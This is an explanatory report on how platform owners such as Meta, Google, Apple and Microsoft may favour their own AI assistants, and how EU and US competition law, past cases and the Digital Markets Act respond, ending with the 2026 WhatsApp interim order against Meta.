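# How platforms favour their own AI models, and how competition law responds

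## How a platform can favour its own AI model

In March 2025 Meta added an AI assistant, Meta AI, to its messaging app WhatsApp for users in Europe. It put a blue circle for the assistant on the home screen and let people ask it questions from the search bar. Users could not turn it off. Davies (2025) points out in *Innovation or Infringement?* that OpenAI's ChatGPT was also on WhatsApp by that summer, as an experiment, but without a button on the home screen or a place in the search bar.

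Self-preferencing is competition lawyers' term for a platform treating its own product better than rival products that depend on the platform. A platform is a service through which other firms reach users, such as a search engine, a phone's operating system, a messaging app or an office suite. The owners of the largest platforms now also offer AI assistants and can steer users towards them. In July 2025, Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into Meta's addition of its AI assistant to WhatsApp, and authorities elsewhere have since taken up similar cases. The question in each case is whether the owner has improved its platform, kept better products from its users, or both.

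### Platform, assistant and model

An AI model is the trained system that produces text, images or actions. An AI assistant is the product a person talks to. One company may own the model, the assistant and the platform on which the assistant appears, as Meta does with Meta AI on WhatsApp, but many products combine parts from different companies. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would power Siri, Apple's assistant. *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper by the International Center for Law & Economics, reports that Microsoft put its Copilot assistant into its Office programs while relying heavily on OpenAI's models, and only later combined them with its own. The paper doubts that authorities should extend to AI their past approach to big technology companies.

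| Product | Who owns the platform | Who owns the assistant | Whose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI on WhatsApp | Meta | Meta | Meta |
| AI Overviews in Google Search | Google | Google | Google |
| Copilot in Office, at first | Microsoft | Microsoft | Largely OpenAI |
| The new Siri on iPhones | Apple | Apple | Google, adapted for Apple |
| ChatGPT on WhatsApp, 2025 | Meta | OpenAI | OpenAI |

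A company can promote its own assistant heavily and still send users' questions to another company's model. A rule that opens a phone to rival assistants also does not settle which model the phone's built-in assistant uses. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Scott Morton (2026) raises the concern that, through Siri, Google's model could become the built-in one on both main phone systems, including Google's own Android. She adds that outsiders know few details of the Siri contract and cannot yet judge its effects.

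### Five channels

**Ranking and placement.** A platform decides what appears in the few spots on its screen that most people look at. Google shows AI Overviews, summaries written by Gemini, above its ordinary search results. Ramzanali and Thayer, who want American courts to break Google up, report that over 43% of Google searches returned one in May 2026.

**Bundling and tying.** Bundling means supplying two products together, and tying means requiring users to take one to get the other. Two free products are tied if users cannot get the first without the second, as was the case with WhatsApp and Meta AI in Europe.

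**Defaults and preinstallation.** A default is the option a user gets without choosing. The user may be free to change it, but has to know that an alternative exists and find it. Scott Morton notes that on Android phones in mid-2026, a long press on the home button opened Google's own tools.

**Access terms for rivals.** Even when users can install a rival assistant, the platform owner controls what it can do. Scott Morton lists what an assistant needs from a phone: a way for the user to call it up, access to what is on the screen and to data in other apps, the ability to act in those apps, and use of the phone's chips and built-in models. Without these, a rival assistant can answer questions but cannot look up a meeting or send a reply for the user. An owner can also keep rivals off the platform entirely. ICLE cites Meta's October 2025 terms, which barred firms from WhatsApp's business service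 if an AI assistant was the main thing they offered.

**Upload rules.** The owner of a platform that hosts users' work decides which AI-generated content to accept, how to label it and whether to recommend it. For example, a video site that also owns a video generator could mark clips from other generators as synthetic and recommend them less, while leaving clips from its own tool unmarked. Creators would then have a reason to switch to the site's tool, even though the site still accepted clips from the others. Labelling all AI video the same way would avoid this favouritism.

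A single product can use several of these channels at once, which makes the conduct hard to classify legally. Davies distinguishes tying from self-preferencing by where competition takes place. Self-preferencing requires rivals on the platform that are treated worse there, while tying can occur without any rivals on the platform. Either case could arguably be made against WhatsApp if ChatGPT had only a marginal presence on it.

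Authorities fear foreclosure in all of them, which means shutting rivals out of customers or inputs so that they cannot compete effectively. Motta (2022) stresses in *Self-Preferencing and Foreclosure in Digital Markets* that an owner can do this without a flat refusal, by making its platform less compatible with the rival's product, harder to use or much more expensive.

### Why an owner would shut out a better rival

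A platform often has no reason to favour its own AI model. Economists and lawyers of the Chicago School, a tradition sceptical of antitrust intervention, have argued since the 1950s that a company with one monopoly can collect only one monopoly profit, so it gains nothing by monopolising a neighbouring market. *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (Farrell and Weiser, 2003) makes a broader version of this argument. Good complements, meaning products that make the platform more useful, raise what people will pay for the platform, so its owner profits from them even when another company makes them.

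Take an invented phone company that faces no serious competitor. With the company's own assistant, a phone is worth $200 a year to each user. With a rival's better assistant it is worth $230. Either assistant costs $10 a year per user to run, and the rival, which has competitors of its own, charges exactly that. (Leave out the cost of making the phone, which is the same throughout.)

If the company allows the rival's assistant on its phone, a user will pay $220 for the phone and $10 for the assistant, and the company earns $220. If it excludes the rival, the user will pay no more than $200 for the phone and the company's own assistant together, and the company keeps $190 after running costs. Exclusion therefore costs the company $30 per user per year, which is how much less its own assistant is worth to the user. Charging separately for the assistant would not help, because the user would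 still pay no more than $200 in total.

Now suppose the rival's assistant runs on any phone. After using it for a year, people care less which phone they carry, so other makers become credible alternatives and the company has to cut its price to $140.

| Company's earnings per user over two years | Rival let in | Rival shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Its hold on phones is safe | $220 + $220 = $440 | $190 + $190 = $380 |
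| The rival's assistant weakens that hold in year two | $220 + $140 = $360 | $190 + $190 = $380 |

In the second row, the company makes $20 more per user by excluding the rival. Each user loses $80, because they pay $400 for a phone and assistant worth $400 to them, when with the rival let in they would have paid $380 for a phone and assistant worth $460. In this example, excluding the rival is more profitable if the company expects the rival to push its price down by more than $60.

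So the Chicago argument fails when the rival threatens the platform itself. Farrell and Weiser's real-world example is Microsoft in the 1990s. Netscape's web browser made Windows more useful at the time, but it might later have let programs run without depending on Windows, and Microsoft set out to undermine it. AI assistants fit this pattern fairly well. Although ICLE argues against intervention, it observes that AI assistants may displace search engines and other gateways, and that people can already shop and book through ChatGPT without leaving it.

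The phone company could profit from a good rival assistant only because it sells phones. Motta's explanation of Google's conduct in comparison shopping starts from the fact that Google charged neither searchers nor the websites in its ordinary results, so it earned no fee from a good rival service. If a platform owner in that position earns $5 a year from each user of its own assistant and nothing from users of a rival's, it gains immediately by excluding the rival. It might not do so if it could charge the rival for access.

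Usage data can supply another motive. People's questions and corrections help a developer improve its assistant, so an owner that diverts users from a rival may later have the better product, because the rival has too few users to keep up. Scott Morton thinks this could quickly tip the whole market towards Google. Choi, Jeon and Whinston (2025) model a related mechanism in *Tying with Network Effects*, for products that become more valuable as more people use them. Customers who badly want the platform accept a bundle that includes an inferior product, which makes that product more attractive to the next customers, and everyone can end up using it. For complements, they find that the Chicago result holds if the platform is a pure monopoly but can fail if an inferior alternative to the platform exists, which is more common. Their model is about network effects, so it applies to usage data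 only to the extent that one person's use improves the assistant for others.

Commentators disagree about how much a platform's favouring helps its own AI model. ICLE argues that users of AI models benefit little from other people using them, and that proprietary data matter less than people expected. It puts Meta AI's market share below 1% in January 2026, after most of a year on WhatsApp in Europe. That is a small share for a model in such a prominent position, if the figure includes questions typed inside WhatsApp. Ramzanali and Thayer point to Gemini, which reached a billion monthly users in August 2026, days after ChatGPT did, and they give much of the credit to Google's other products. But Google had also released a much stronger model in November 2025, and the user total is not enough to tell how much of the growth came from each.

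Finally, an owner may accept losses now in return for later revenue. In the phone example, a company that shuts out a threatening rival earns $30 less in the first year and $50 more in the second. With AI assistants, the later revenue could include commissions on purchases and bookings as well as subscriptions, so a company might run its own assistant at a loss, and keep rivals out, for longer than its current income would justify.

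A platform owner can gain from bundling its own product even if customers keep using a rival's. *Why Tie a Product Consumers Do Not Use?* (Carlton, Gans and Waldman, 2007) gives an example in which Microsoft builds a media player into Windows when a better one exists. When the two products are sold separately, Microsoft earns $13 per customer from Windows and the rival earns $10 from the better player. Once Windows includes a player, customers will pay only a little extra for the better one. The rival's profit drops to $3 and Microsoft's rises to $18, even though every customer still buys and uses the rival's player. A free AI assistant already on the phone could push down the price of a better one in the same way.

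Each of these theoretical models shows only that exclusion can be profitable under its stated conditions. Whether those conditions hold for a given company is an empirical question.

### What users gain from integration

One gain from joint ownership is a lower price. When two firms with market power each add a margin to their half of a combined product, the total price is higher than a single firm would choose, and both firms and their customers are worse off. A joint owner removes the second margin. Farrell and Weiser add that new products often need new connections between platform and application, which one company can design faster than an industry can agree on a standard. They also argue that a single owner can vouch for the two working together. For an AI assistant, this could mean quicker answers and fewer failures when it acts inside other apps.

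A built-in assistant is also easy to start using, even for people who would never compare assistants, install one and open an account. Security matters too, because an assistant that reads mail and operates a banking app could do serious damage in the wrong hands. Apple has often argued that opening its system to others would harm privacy and security. Scott Morton replies that users are asking for assistants that read their messages, and that Apple could set standards for any rival that wants access.

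ICLE also argues that most firms in this market, including those trying to catch up with ChatGPT, compete by building AI into their existing products. An American judge accepted much the same reasoning when he declined to stop Google from favouring Gemini.

Most of these gains come from adding an assistant, and fewer depend on obstructing rival assistants. In Motta's model of a search engine, consumers benefit when the engine adds its own comparison service and lose when it then demotes rival services. Adding and obstructing are harder to separate in practice, because an interface that outsiders can rely on takes work and can slow down changes. That might explain why rivals get a new function some months late, but hardly why they never get it.

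### What competition law asks

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) describe how the Commission applies the EU rule against abuse of a dominant position. The test consists of four questions.

1. Does the company have market power? Being dominant is lawful, but it brings a special responsibility not to distort competition. According to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026), a law firm's client note, dominance is generally unlikely below a 40% market share, though not ruled out.
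2. Does the conduct depart from competition on the merits, that is, from winning customers with a better or cheaper product?
3. Is it capable of excluding rivals? As Davies explains, an authority has to show the capability, and need not wait until rivals have gone.
4. Is there a justification? A company can argue that the conduct was objectively necessary, or that it produced gains which outweigh the harm. For the second defence the gains must be verifiable, consumers must get a fair share of them, the conduct must be indispensable to achieving them, and effective competition must survive.

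The hypothetical phone company would fail on the first three. On the fourth, it might cite security as a justification, and an authority would ask whether permission screens or an entry standard for assistants could have protected users just as well.

Abbott (2026) objects in *Competing Too Well* that the guidelines still leave the Commission wide room to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful exclusion. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for competition, said in September 2026 that a key aim of her enforcement has been to stop large technology companies from extending past dominance into AI. American courts are more sceptical. Farrell and Weiser trace their reluctance to police this kind of leverage largely to the Chicago argument, and Motta judges the conditions for finding an unlawful refusal to deal much stricter in the United States than in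 Europe.

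## The legal precedents and the Digital Markets Act

European authorities can draw on four older cases when they act against a platform owner for favouring its own AI. The cases concern a media player, a price-comparison service, a search app and an app for drivers of electric cars. In each, a company used its control of a platform to favour its own products and lost in court. The proof required of the authority differed considerably from case to case. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law from 2022, removes the need for much of that proof by setting duties for the largest platforms in advance.

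### Tying: Microsoft's media player

In the early 2000s everyone who bought Windows also got Windows Media Player, Microsoft's program for playing music and video. Companies such as RealNetworks offered players of their own. In March 2004 the Commission decided that Microsoft had unlawfully tied its player to Windows and had also unlawfully withheld technical information from makers of rival server software. It fined the company €497 million and ordered it to offer a version of Windows without the player. The Court of First Instance (2007), the EU's lower court, now named the General Court, upheld both findings. It approved four conditions for abusive tying:

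1. The company is dominant in the market for the main product.
2. The main product and the added one are separate products.
3. Customers cannot get the main product without the added one.
4. The practice forecloses competition.

Nobody disputed Microsoft's dominance. To decide whether the products were separate, the judges looked at what consumers wanted. Independent firms made media players, Microsoft offered its own player for other operating systems, and a fair number of people still got rival players even though Windows came with one. Microsoft pointed out that it charged nothing extra for the player and obliged nobody to use it, but the court considered both facts irrelevant to the third condition. On foreclosure, the court accepted that a player on practically every new PC gave users less reason to look for another and PC makers less reason to install one. The Commission only had to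 show a significant risk to competition in the near future.

An AI assistant inside a messaging app or an office suite could meet these conditions, and being free would not exempt it. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT as a standalone product, which is good evidence of separate demand. The argument is weaker for smaller AI functions. Few people would look for a separate tool that only shortens emails, so a court could well regard that feature as part of the email program.

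The remedy in the Microsoft case had little effect. Microsoft could still sell Windows with the player, and hardly anyone bought the version without it because the price was the same. An order to offer a platform without its assistant might fail for the same reason.

### Self-preferencing: Google Shopping

From 2008 Google showed results from its own price-comparison service in illustrated boxes near the top of its search page. Rival comparison sites could appear only as plain blue links, which Google's ranking algorithms tended to push down the page. Google did not apply the same algorithms to its own service. In June 2017 the Commission found this to be an abuse in 13 countries and fined Google €2.42 billion. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, upheld the fine in September 2024.

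That ruling does not ban all self-preferencing, though it is often cited as if it did. In its full judgment (2024), the Court of Justice said that a dominant company does not, as a general rule, depart from competition on the merits just by treating its own products better than its rivals'. Google did so because it both promoted its own results and demoted those of others, in a market with particular features. Comparison sites needed visitors from Google, since more visitors attracted more merchants, and more merchants made the sites more useful. Searchers mostly looked at the first three to five results and tended to assume that the most visible ones were the most relevant. The sites could not replace the lost visits through apps, advertising or other search engines.

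Google objected that these features described the effects of its conduct and were irrelevant to whether the conduct itself was improper. The judges disagreed, because the context helped to show that Google's comparison service had succeeded because of its treatment on the page rather than because it was better. Google also argued that it could not show rivals' results as reliably as its own, but the Court of Justice hears appeals only on points of law and would not reconsider that question.

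The Commission did not object to Google promoting comparison results it considered relevant, as long as Google promoted its rivals' results in the same way. An authority relying on the case against an AI product therefore has to show that the platform treats a similar rival product worse and that the rival depends on the platform for its users. A specialised search service that gets most of its visitors from Google is in much the same position as the comparison sites were. OpenAI depends less on other platforms because people can open ChatGPT directly, so it would have trouble showing that it could not replace the users it might have found through a rival's platform.

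### Preinstallation: Google Android

A phone maker that wanted Google's Play Store, where most Android users get their apps, had to install Google Search and the Chrome browser. It also had to promise not to sell devices running any version of Android that Google had not approved. Some phone makers and network operators received a share of Google's advertising revenue on condition that they installed no rival search service on an agreed range of devices. In July 2018 the Commission treated these terms as a single strategy to protect Google's dominance in search and fined the company €4.34 billion. In 2022 the General Court rejected part of the finding on revenue sharing and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion, which the Court of Justice confirmed on 2 July 2026 in *Google Android*.

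Android users were free to install other search apps, and Google argued that people used its app because it was good. The judges accepted that users had a "status quo bias" towards preinstalled apps. Google had not shown that users' preferences or the quality of its services alone explained why people used its app.

The case also settled that an authority does not always have to work out what would have happened without the conduct, or apply the as-efficient-competitor test, which asks whether the conduct could drive out a rival that is as efficient as the dominant company. Google had put that test at the centre of its defence, and PPC Land's *Google loses efficiency test defense* (2026) rates the rejection of that defence as more important in the long run than the fine. The rejection could matter a lot for AI, because a new assistant with few users has higher costs per user and less feedback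 to learn from. If the test were always required, a dominant company could often argue that the rival it kept out was less efficient anyway.

However, the restrictions in this case were in contracts with other companies. Apple makes its own phones, so it needs no such contract to put Siri on them. An authority that objected to a company putting its assistant on its own devices would have to rely on the media player case or the DMA instead.

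### Access: from Bronner to Android Auto

A company is normally free to choose whom it deals with, even if it is dominant. The leading case, from 1998, concerned Oscar Bronner, whose company published a small Austrian newspaper. It wanted a much larger publisher, Mediaprint, to deliver the paper through its nationwide home-delivery network in return for payment. The Court of Justice held that refusing access to such a network is an abuse only on three conditions:

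- The refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access.
- The refusal has no objective justification.
- The network is indispensable to that company's business, with no actual or potential substitute.

Bronner's paper could reach readers by post and through shops and kiosks, so the indispensability requirement was not met. The three requirements, known as the Bronner conditions, protect property and freedom of contract. They also protect the incentive to build, since a company that must share whatever it builds has less reason to build it.

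Platform owners therefore tend to describe complaints against them as demands for access. In the Shopping case, Google argued that its rivals were really asking for space in its boxes. The Court of Justice held that comparison sites already had access to the results page, but on worse terms than Google's own service, and that the Bronner conditions do not apply to unfair terms of access. The conditions still seemed to apply to outright refusals of access.

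A case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen, tested that. In 2018 the Italian energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an app that let drivers find and reserve charging points. Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto. Google refused, at first because it had templates only for media and messaging apps, and later because of security and the cost of making a new template. Google's own apps Maps and Waze worked with Android Auto. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million in 2021. Google appealed, and Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

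The Italian judges had asked whether a platform could count as indispensable if it merely made an app more convenient to use. On a strict reading of *Bronner* the answer was probably no, because people could still use JuicePass on their phones. In *Android Auto* (2025), the Court of Justice addressed the broader question of whether indispensability was needed at all. It held that it is not where a dominant company developed a platform "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use it" and the platform makes the app more attractive to consumers. Unlike Mediaprint's delivery network in *Bronner*, which was built for its own newspapers, Android Auto was built partly for other companies' apps, so an order to admit one more would not fundamentally change Google's business. A refusal can be abusive even if the excluded app and its competitors keep growing, because the market might have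 grown more without the refusal.

The owner of such a platform can still refuse access if it would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or if it is technically impossible. The lack of a suitable template does not by itself justify a refusal. The owner then has to make one within a reasonable time and may charge an appropriate fee.

Google argued before Italy's Council of State that Android might be open but Android Auto was a closed product. The judges rejected this, partly because Google had already let in another company's app. They also found that an internal Google document pointed to a policy choice rather than a security concern. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, Google won only on the size of the fine, which the authority had to recalculate because Google had issued a final template in April 2021.

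*A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine*, an article in the journal *European Papers*, criticises the new rule on two grounds. First, the rule applies to companies that have never dealt with the rival, so it interferes more than earlier exceptions did with their property and their incentive to invest. Second, it is hard to tell which platforms their owners built for others to use. The first iPhone, in 2007, ran no outside apps, and Facebook began as a largely closed network. The article warns that the Bronner conditions may never protect a digital platform again, since nearly every platform ends up relying on third parties.

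Phone systems and app stores exist largely to carry other firms' products, so an AI developer can probably avoid the Bronner conditions there. It is less clear whether the same holds for individual functions. Suppose a phone maker lets outside apps run but has always reserved the assistant button for its own assistant. The maker would say that it built the button for itself, and the developer would reply that the button is part of a system built for third parties, citing Google's failure to separate Android Auto from Android. I think the Android Auto ruling favours the developer, though the judges in that case did not have to decide about a single function.

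### How American law differs

American courts also judged Microsoft. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court in Washington considered how the company had treated the rival browser Netscape. Microsoft had forbidden PC makers to remove its own browser, Internet Explorer, from the desktop. It had also left Internet Explorer off the list of programs that users could uninstall, and had mixed the browser's code with Windows code, so that deleting it would damage the system.

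The government first had to show that the conduct harmed competition. Microsoft could then offer a legitimate reason for it, and the government could rebut that reason or show that the harm outweighed the benefit. Microsoft lost on mixing the code and blocking removal because it offered no adequate reason for either. Windows also sometimes opened Internet Explorer even when the user had chosen a different default, but Microsoft won on that point because the government did not answer its technical explanations.

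The judges found that Microsoft had broken the law by protecting its monopoly in operating systems, but rejected the claim that it had tried to monopolise browsers. They did not treat bundling its browser with its operating system as automatically illegal, because adding functions to platform software may bring benefits. They sent the tying claim back for the bundle's harms and benefits to be weighed, and the government dropped it. They also set aside an order to split the company.

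An American plaintiff therefore does best to argue, as in the second year of the phone example, that the rival assistant threatens the owner's hold on phones. In Europe it can be enough to show that a dominant company distorts competition in the neighbouring market for assistants. In the United States a plaintiff who relies on that market must show at least a dangerous probability that the company will monopolise it, which is hard while several strong assistants compete.

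The American duty to deal with rivals is weaker as well. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985) the Supreme Court held a ski company liable for ending a joint ticket with its smaller neighbour, although the ticket had been profitable. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) it described that case as "at or near the outer boundary" of antitrust liability and declined to hold a telephone company liable for giving rivals poor service on its network. A platform that admits a rival assistant and later expels it is somewhat closer to *Aspen* than one that never admitted it. Congress has not changed this. A bill to stop the largest platforms from unfairly preferring their own products passed the Senate's judiciary committee in January 2022 but never came to a vote of the full Senate.

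### The Digital Markets Act

Under the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), the Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper and lists which of its services are subject to the Act's duties. These are called core platform services and fall into ten categories, including search engines, operating systems, browsers, messaging services, cloud computing and virtual assistants.

The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has an annual EU turnover of €7.5 billion or a market value of €75 billion, and its service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU for three years running. A company that reaches these thresholds must notify the Commission within two months, and can argue that it should be exempt. The Commission can also designate a company below the thresholds after a market investigation. A company has six months to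 comply after the Commission lists its service.

In April 2026 there were seven gatekeepers with 23 listed services, including Google Search, Android, Apple's iOS, Windows, YouTube and WhatsApp. On 8 December the Commission added Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, the first cloud services it had designated, although neither had met the numerical thresholds.

The Commission does not have to define a market in order to enforce these duties, or show that a gatekeeper is dominant or that its conduct harmed anyone. It is the gatekeeper that must demonstrate compliance. Nor can it plead, as it could under Article 102, that the benefits of its conduct outweigh the harm. Six duties matter most for AI:

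| Article | What a gatekeeper must do | Use in an AI case | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5(8) | Not make people "subscribe to, or register with" one core platform service to use another | Forbids a compulsory account with its virtual assistant | Only for services on the Commission's list or with enough users |
| 6(3) | Let users uninstall apps and "easily change" defaults | Users can give an assistant's button or key to a rival | A choice screen only for listed search engines, browsers and virtual assistants |
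| 6(5) | Not favour its own services "in ranking" | Covers AI products that Google Search ranks above similar ones | Does not reach operating systems or messaging apps |
| 6(7) | Give others free, "effective interoperability" with the features its own services use | Rival assistants can use the same phone functions | Strictly necessary measures to protect the system's integrity |
| 6(11) | Share search data with rival search engines on fair terms | Could help AI chatbots that search the web | Personal data must be anonymous |
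| 6(12) | Offer "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory" access | Protects AI apps in app stores | Only app stores, search engines and social networks |

The definitions make some of these duties broader than they look. A search result is information "in any format", including a direct answer, so a gatekeeper cannot escape the ranking rule just by replacing links with text written by a model. It is harder to say whether such text is a separate service that Google favours or simply what a search engine now produces, and the dispute over AI answers in Google Search depends partly on the answer.

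The Act's duties are more limited for WhatsApp. Article 5(8) probably does not cover Meta's AI button in the app, because the button requires no separate registration, and the rules on ranking and fair access do not apply to messaging apps. Article 7 opens WhatsApp only to other messaging services, so that their users can exchange messages with WhatsApp users. This may help explain why the Commission turned to Article 102 when Meta excluded rival assistants from the app.

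Article 6(7) goes further than the ruling on Android Auto. A gatekeeper must give access free of charge, whereas Google could have charged Enel a fee, and nobody has to show that a refusal would hinder competition. But the article is very general, and does not list the phone features an assistant needs or say how well they must work for third parties. The Commission can settle these details in a specification decision, which sets out what a gatekeeper must do without finding a breach or imposing a fine. It has six months from opening proceedings to do so, and in January 2026 it opened them for Android and AI services and for Google's search data.

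### Has the Commission designated an AI assistant?

None of the 23 services on the April list of Digital Markets Act (DMA) designations is a virtual assistant, and the December additions were cloud services. ChatGPT was designated in August 2026 under the Digital Services Act, a separate law that deals mainly with illegal content and risks to the public (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). That designation places none of the DMA's duties on OpenAI.

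The Digital Markets Act's category of virtual assistant dates from the time of Alexa and the first Siri. It covers software that processes "demands, tasks or questions" and, on that basis, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. A chatbot that books a table or sends a message seems to fit this definition quite well, but one that only answers questions from its training may fall outside it.

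The thresholds are another obstacle because they require a minimum number of businesses that reach customers through the assistant, and until recently most AI assistants had few. An assistant that first connected shops with buyers in 2025 could hardly have three qualifying years before 2028. In the consultation for the European Commission's review of the law, some respondents asked for a shorter period for this reason. According to the staff paper published with the review, no company had notified the Commission of a virtual assistant meeting the thresholds. The Commission could still designate one after a market investigation, as it has now done for cloud services.

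Lawyers disagree about whether that would be enough. ICLE argues that a company whose only large product is an AI service cannot become a gatekeeper unless that service fits an existing category. It reports a split between those who would interpret the categories more broadly and those who would change the law. *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI* (2025), by CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, examines the categories that might fit, from search engine and browser to virtual assistant.

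If an assistant were designated, first-time users would see a choice of the main alternatives, and the company could not rank its own services first in the assistant's answers. Designation might also reach companies that don't own phones or search engines. OpenAI has no phone operating system, but ChatGPT is the obvious candidate by number of users, so a law meant to open platforms to challengers could end up regulating the most successful challenger.

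The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published on 28 April, concludes that the DMA is "fit for purpose" and needs no revision for now, but singles out AI as one of the areas that need attention. AI functions inside a listed service are already subject to the duties that apply to that service, and the Commission is checking on this basis whether Google's AI Overviews comply. It will also consider whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants, and whether to open an investigation into adding a new category or updating the duties.

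Many respondents wanted strict enforcement of the present rules. Many others wanted new ones, such as a category for generative AI or a duty on gatekeepers to hand over users' chat histories. A smaller group, which included the gatekeepers, argued that AI was young and highly competitive and that intervention would be premature. The Commission answered that parts of the industry already share traits with older digital markets, such as economies of scale and vertical integration, and that this justified watching it closely. In December its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, promised more investigations into AI and cloud services, according to Stanciuc (2026).

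### Fixed duties or case-by-case law

Critics of the DMA say that fixed duties can block useful integration. Under Article 102, a company can defend a connection between its assistant and its phone by showing that users gain more than rivals lose. Article 6(7) of the DMA requires it to offer rivals the same connection however large the gain, unless it can justify a restriction on grounds of integrity. This adds work to each new function, which the company can avoid by leaving the function out in Europe. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would hold back its new AI features from EU users that year because of the DMA, and the features reached European iPhones in the spring of 2025. Apple was in dispute with the Commission at the time and had an interest in making the law look harmful, so its announcement is weak evidence that the delay was unavoidable.

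The law allows more integration than some of this criticism suggests. A gatekeeper may build an assistant into its phones, improve it and give it away. According to the explanatory part of the law, merely offering a product, "including by means of pre-installation", does not count as a forbidden barrier to switching. But the gatekeeper cannot keep the underlying functions for itself. The harm to innovation therefore depends on how hard each function is to open safely, which differs a lot between, say, letting a rival assistant respond to a spoken name and letting it read the screen.

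The Commission's reply is that competition law, applied case by case, would have taken far longer and cost more. Its record supports the first part:

| Case | Investigation opened | Decision | Court of Justice ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | November 2010 | June 2017 | September 2024 |
| Google Android | April 2015 | July 2018 | July 2026 |
| Android Auto (Italy) | May 2019 | April 2021 | February 2025 |

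The last column overstates the delay a little, because a company normally has to obey a decision while it appeals. But the wait for the decision is still long. Google dropped one of the two kinds of product box at issue in Google Shopping four years before the Commission ruled. AI assistants went from novelty to mass use in less time than that investigation took.

Enforcement under the DMA can also be slow. By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven proceedings for breach. Two had ended in fines, for Apple and Meta, and one had closed after Apple changed its conduct. Four were still running, including a case opened in March 2024 about Google favouring its own services in search. Fixed duties save time when the gatekeeper complies, or when the Commission can specify within six months exactly what the gatekeeper must do. If the company contests what a duty means, much of that saving is lost.

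Under Article 102, the Commission can also act faster by ordering interim measures, which are temporary and take effect before it decides whether there was an abuse. It had rarely used them before 2026, when it turned to them after Meta shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp.

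## Meta AI and rival assistants on WhatsApp

Businesses can connect their own computer systems to WhatsApp and exchange messages with its users through the WhatsApp for Business API, which Meta opened to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. An airline might use it to send boarding passes, and a shop might use it to answer questions about orders. Developers of AI assistants soon used it too, because people could then chat with an assistant just as they chat with a friend. Luzia was the first, in April 2023, followed by Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. Schrepel (2026), in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, takes these dates from the Commission's decision in the case. When Meta built its own assistant into the European version of WhatsApp in March 2025, at least three rivals were already available on it.

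Meta banned general-purpose AI assistants from the interface through new terms dated 15 October 2025. The ban applied at once to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to those already on WhatsApp. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that a shop could still use an AI chatbot for customer support, because the ban covered only companies whose main service was the AI itself. OpenAI told its WhatsApp users to move to the ChatGPT app, and said that over 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp. Microsoft announced in November that Copilot would leave WhatsApp too, according to WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free*.

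Three companies complained to the Commission. Quartz (2026) names two of them: The Interaction Company of California, which makes the assistant Poke, and the French start-up Agentik. The third is Spanish. On 4 December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation covering the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) except Italy, where the national competition authority was about to act. Later that month the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy.

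In February 2026 the Commission sent Meta formal objections and warned that it might issue a temporary order. Meta responded on 4 March by replacing the ban with a fee for each message. It offered this access for 12 months and said that regulators no longer needed to step in immediately, according to TechBriefly's *Meta reverses AI ban on WhatsApp to avoid EU antitrust fine* (2026). The Commission sent further objections in April. Meta then dropped the fee for a month from 13 May while the two sides discussed a settlement. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp on the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, which included free replies.

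### Tying and refusal of access

Regulators have raised two complaints against Meta. The first is that Meta built its assistant into WhatsApp so that users can't have the app without it, which may be unlawful tying. The second is that Meta shut out rival assistants, which may be an unlawful refusal of access. The June 2026 order is based only on the second complaint.

The first complaint was about tying, in the case that Italy's competition authority opened in July 2025. Wolters Kluwer's *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?* (2025), a blog post from the month after the European launch, applies the conditions from the media player case. People pay for ChatGPT, Claude and Le Chat, which suggests separate demand for assistants, and users could not switch Meta AI off. Meta could reply that nobody has to use Meta AI, but the Commission had already rejected a similar argument when it fined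 Meta almost €800 million for building its classified-ads service Marketplace into Facebook. The Commission held that a company can coerce its customers even if they need not use the added product. Meta is appealing that decision.

Foreclosure would be harder to show. The blog post suggests that Meta would gain users and data that its rivals could not, and use them to improve its model. But a market share that ICLE put below 1% is poor evidence that the button was winning the market for Meta, so an authority would have to rely on the effects the button could have later.

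The two complaints also call for different remedies. Meta could answer the tying complaint with an off switch, or by letting users choose which assistant the AI button opens. The blog post also suggests end-to-end encryption, since rivals might not want Meta to see their users' conversations. The June order requires none of these changes. A rival that returns through the business interface is one more contact that people have to find and add, while Meta AI keeps its button on the home screen and its place in the search bar.

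The Commission has since taken over the Italian investigation (European Interest, *European Commission keeps measures over Meta's antitrust breach*, 2026) and says it is still examining all parts of the case. Its two sets of objections and its order concern access, so the order does not remove the blue circle.

### The test for a temporary order

EU law lets the Commission order interim measures on two conditions. The conduct must infringe competition law "at first sight", and there must be an urgent need to act because competition faces serious and irreparable harm. The first condition requires less proof than a final decision, so every finding against Meta in the order is provisional. The second has made the power hard to use. Before this case the Commission had used it only once under the current rules, which date from 2004, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. (The Commission misprinted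 the year as 2009 in its press release on the Meta order.)

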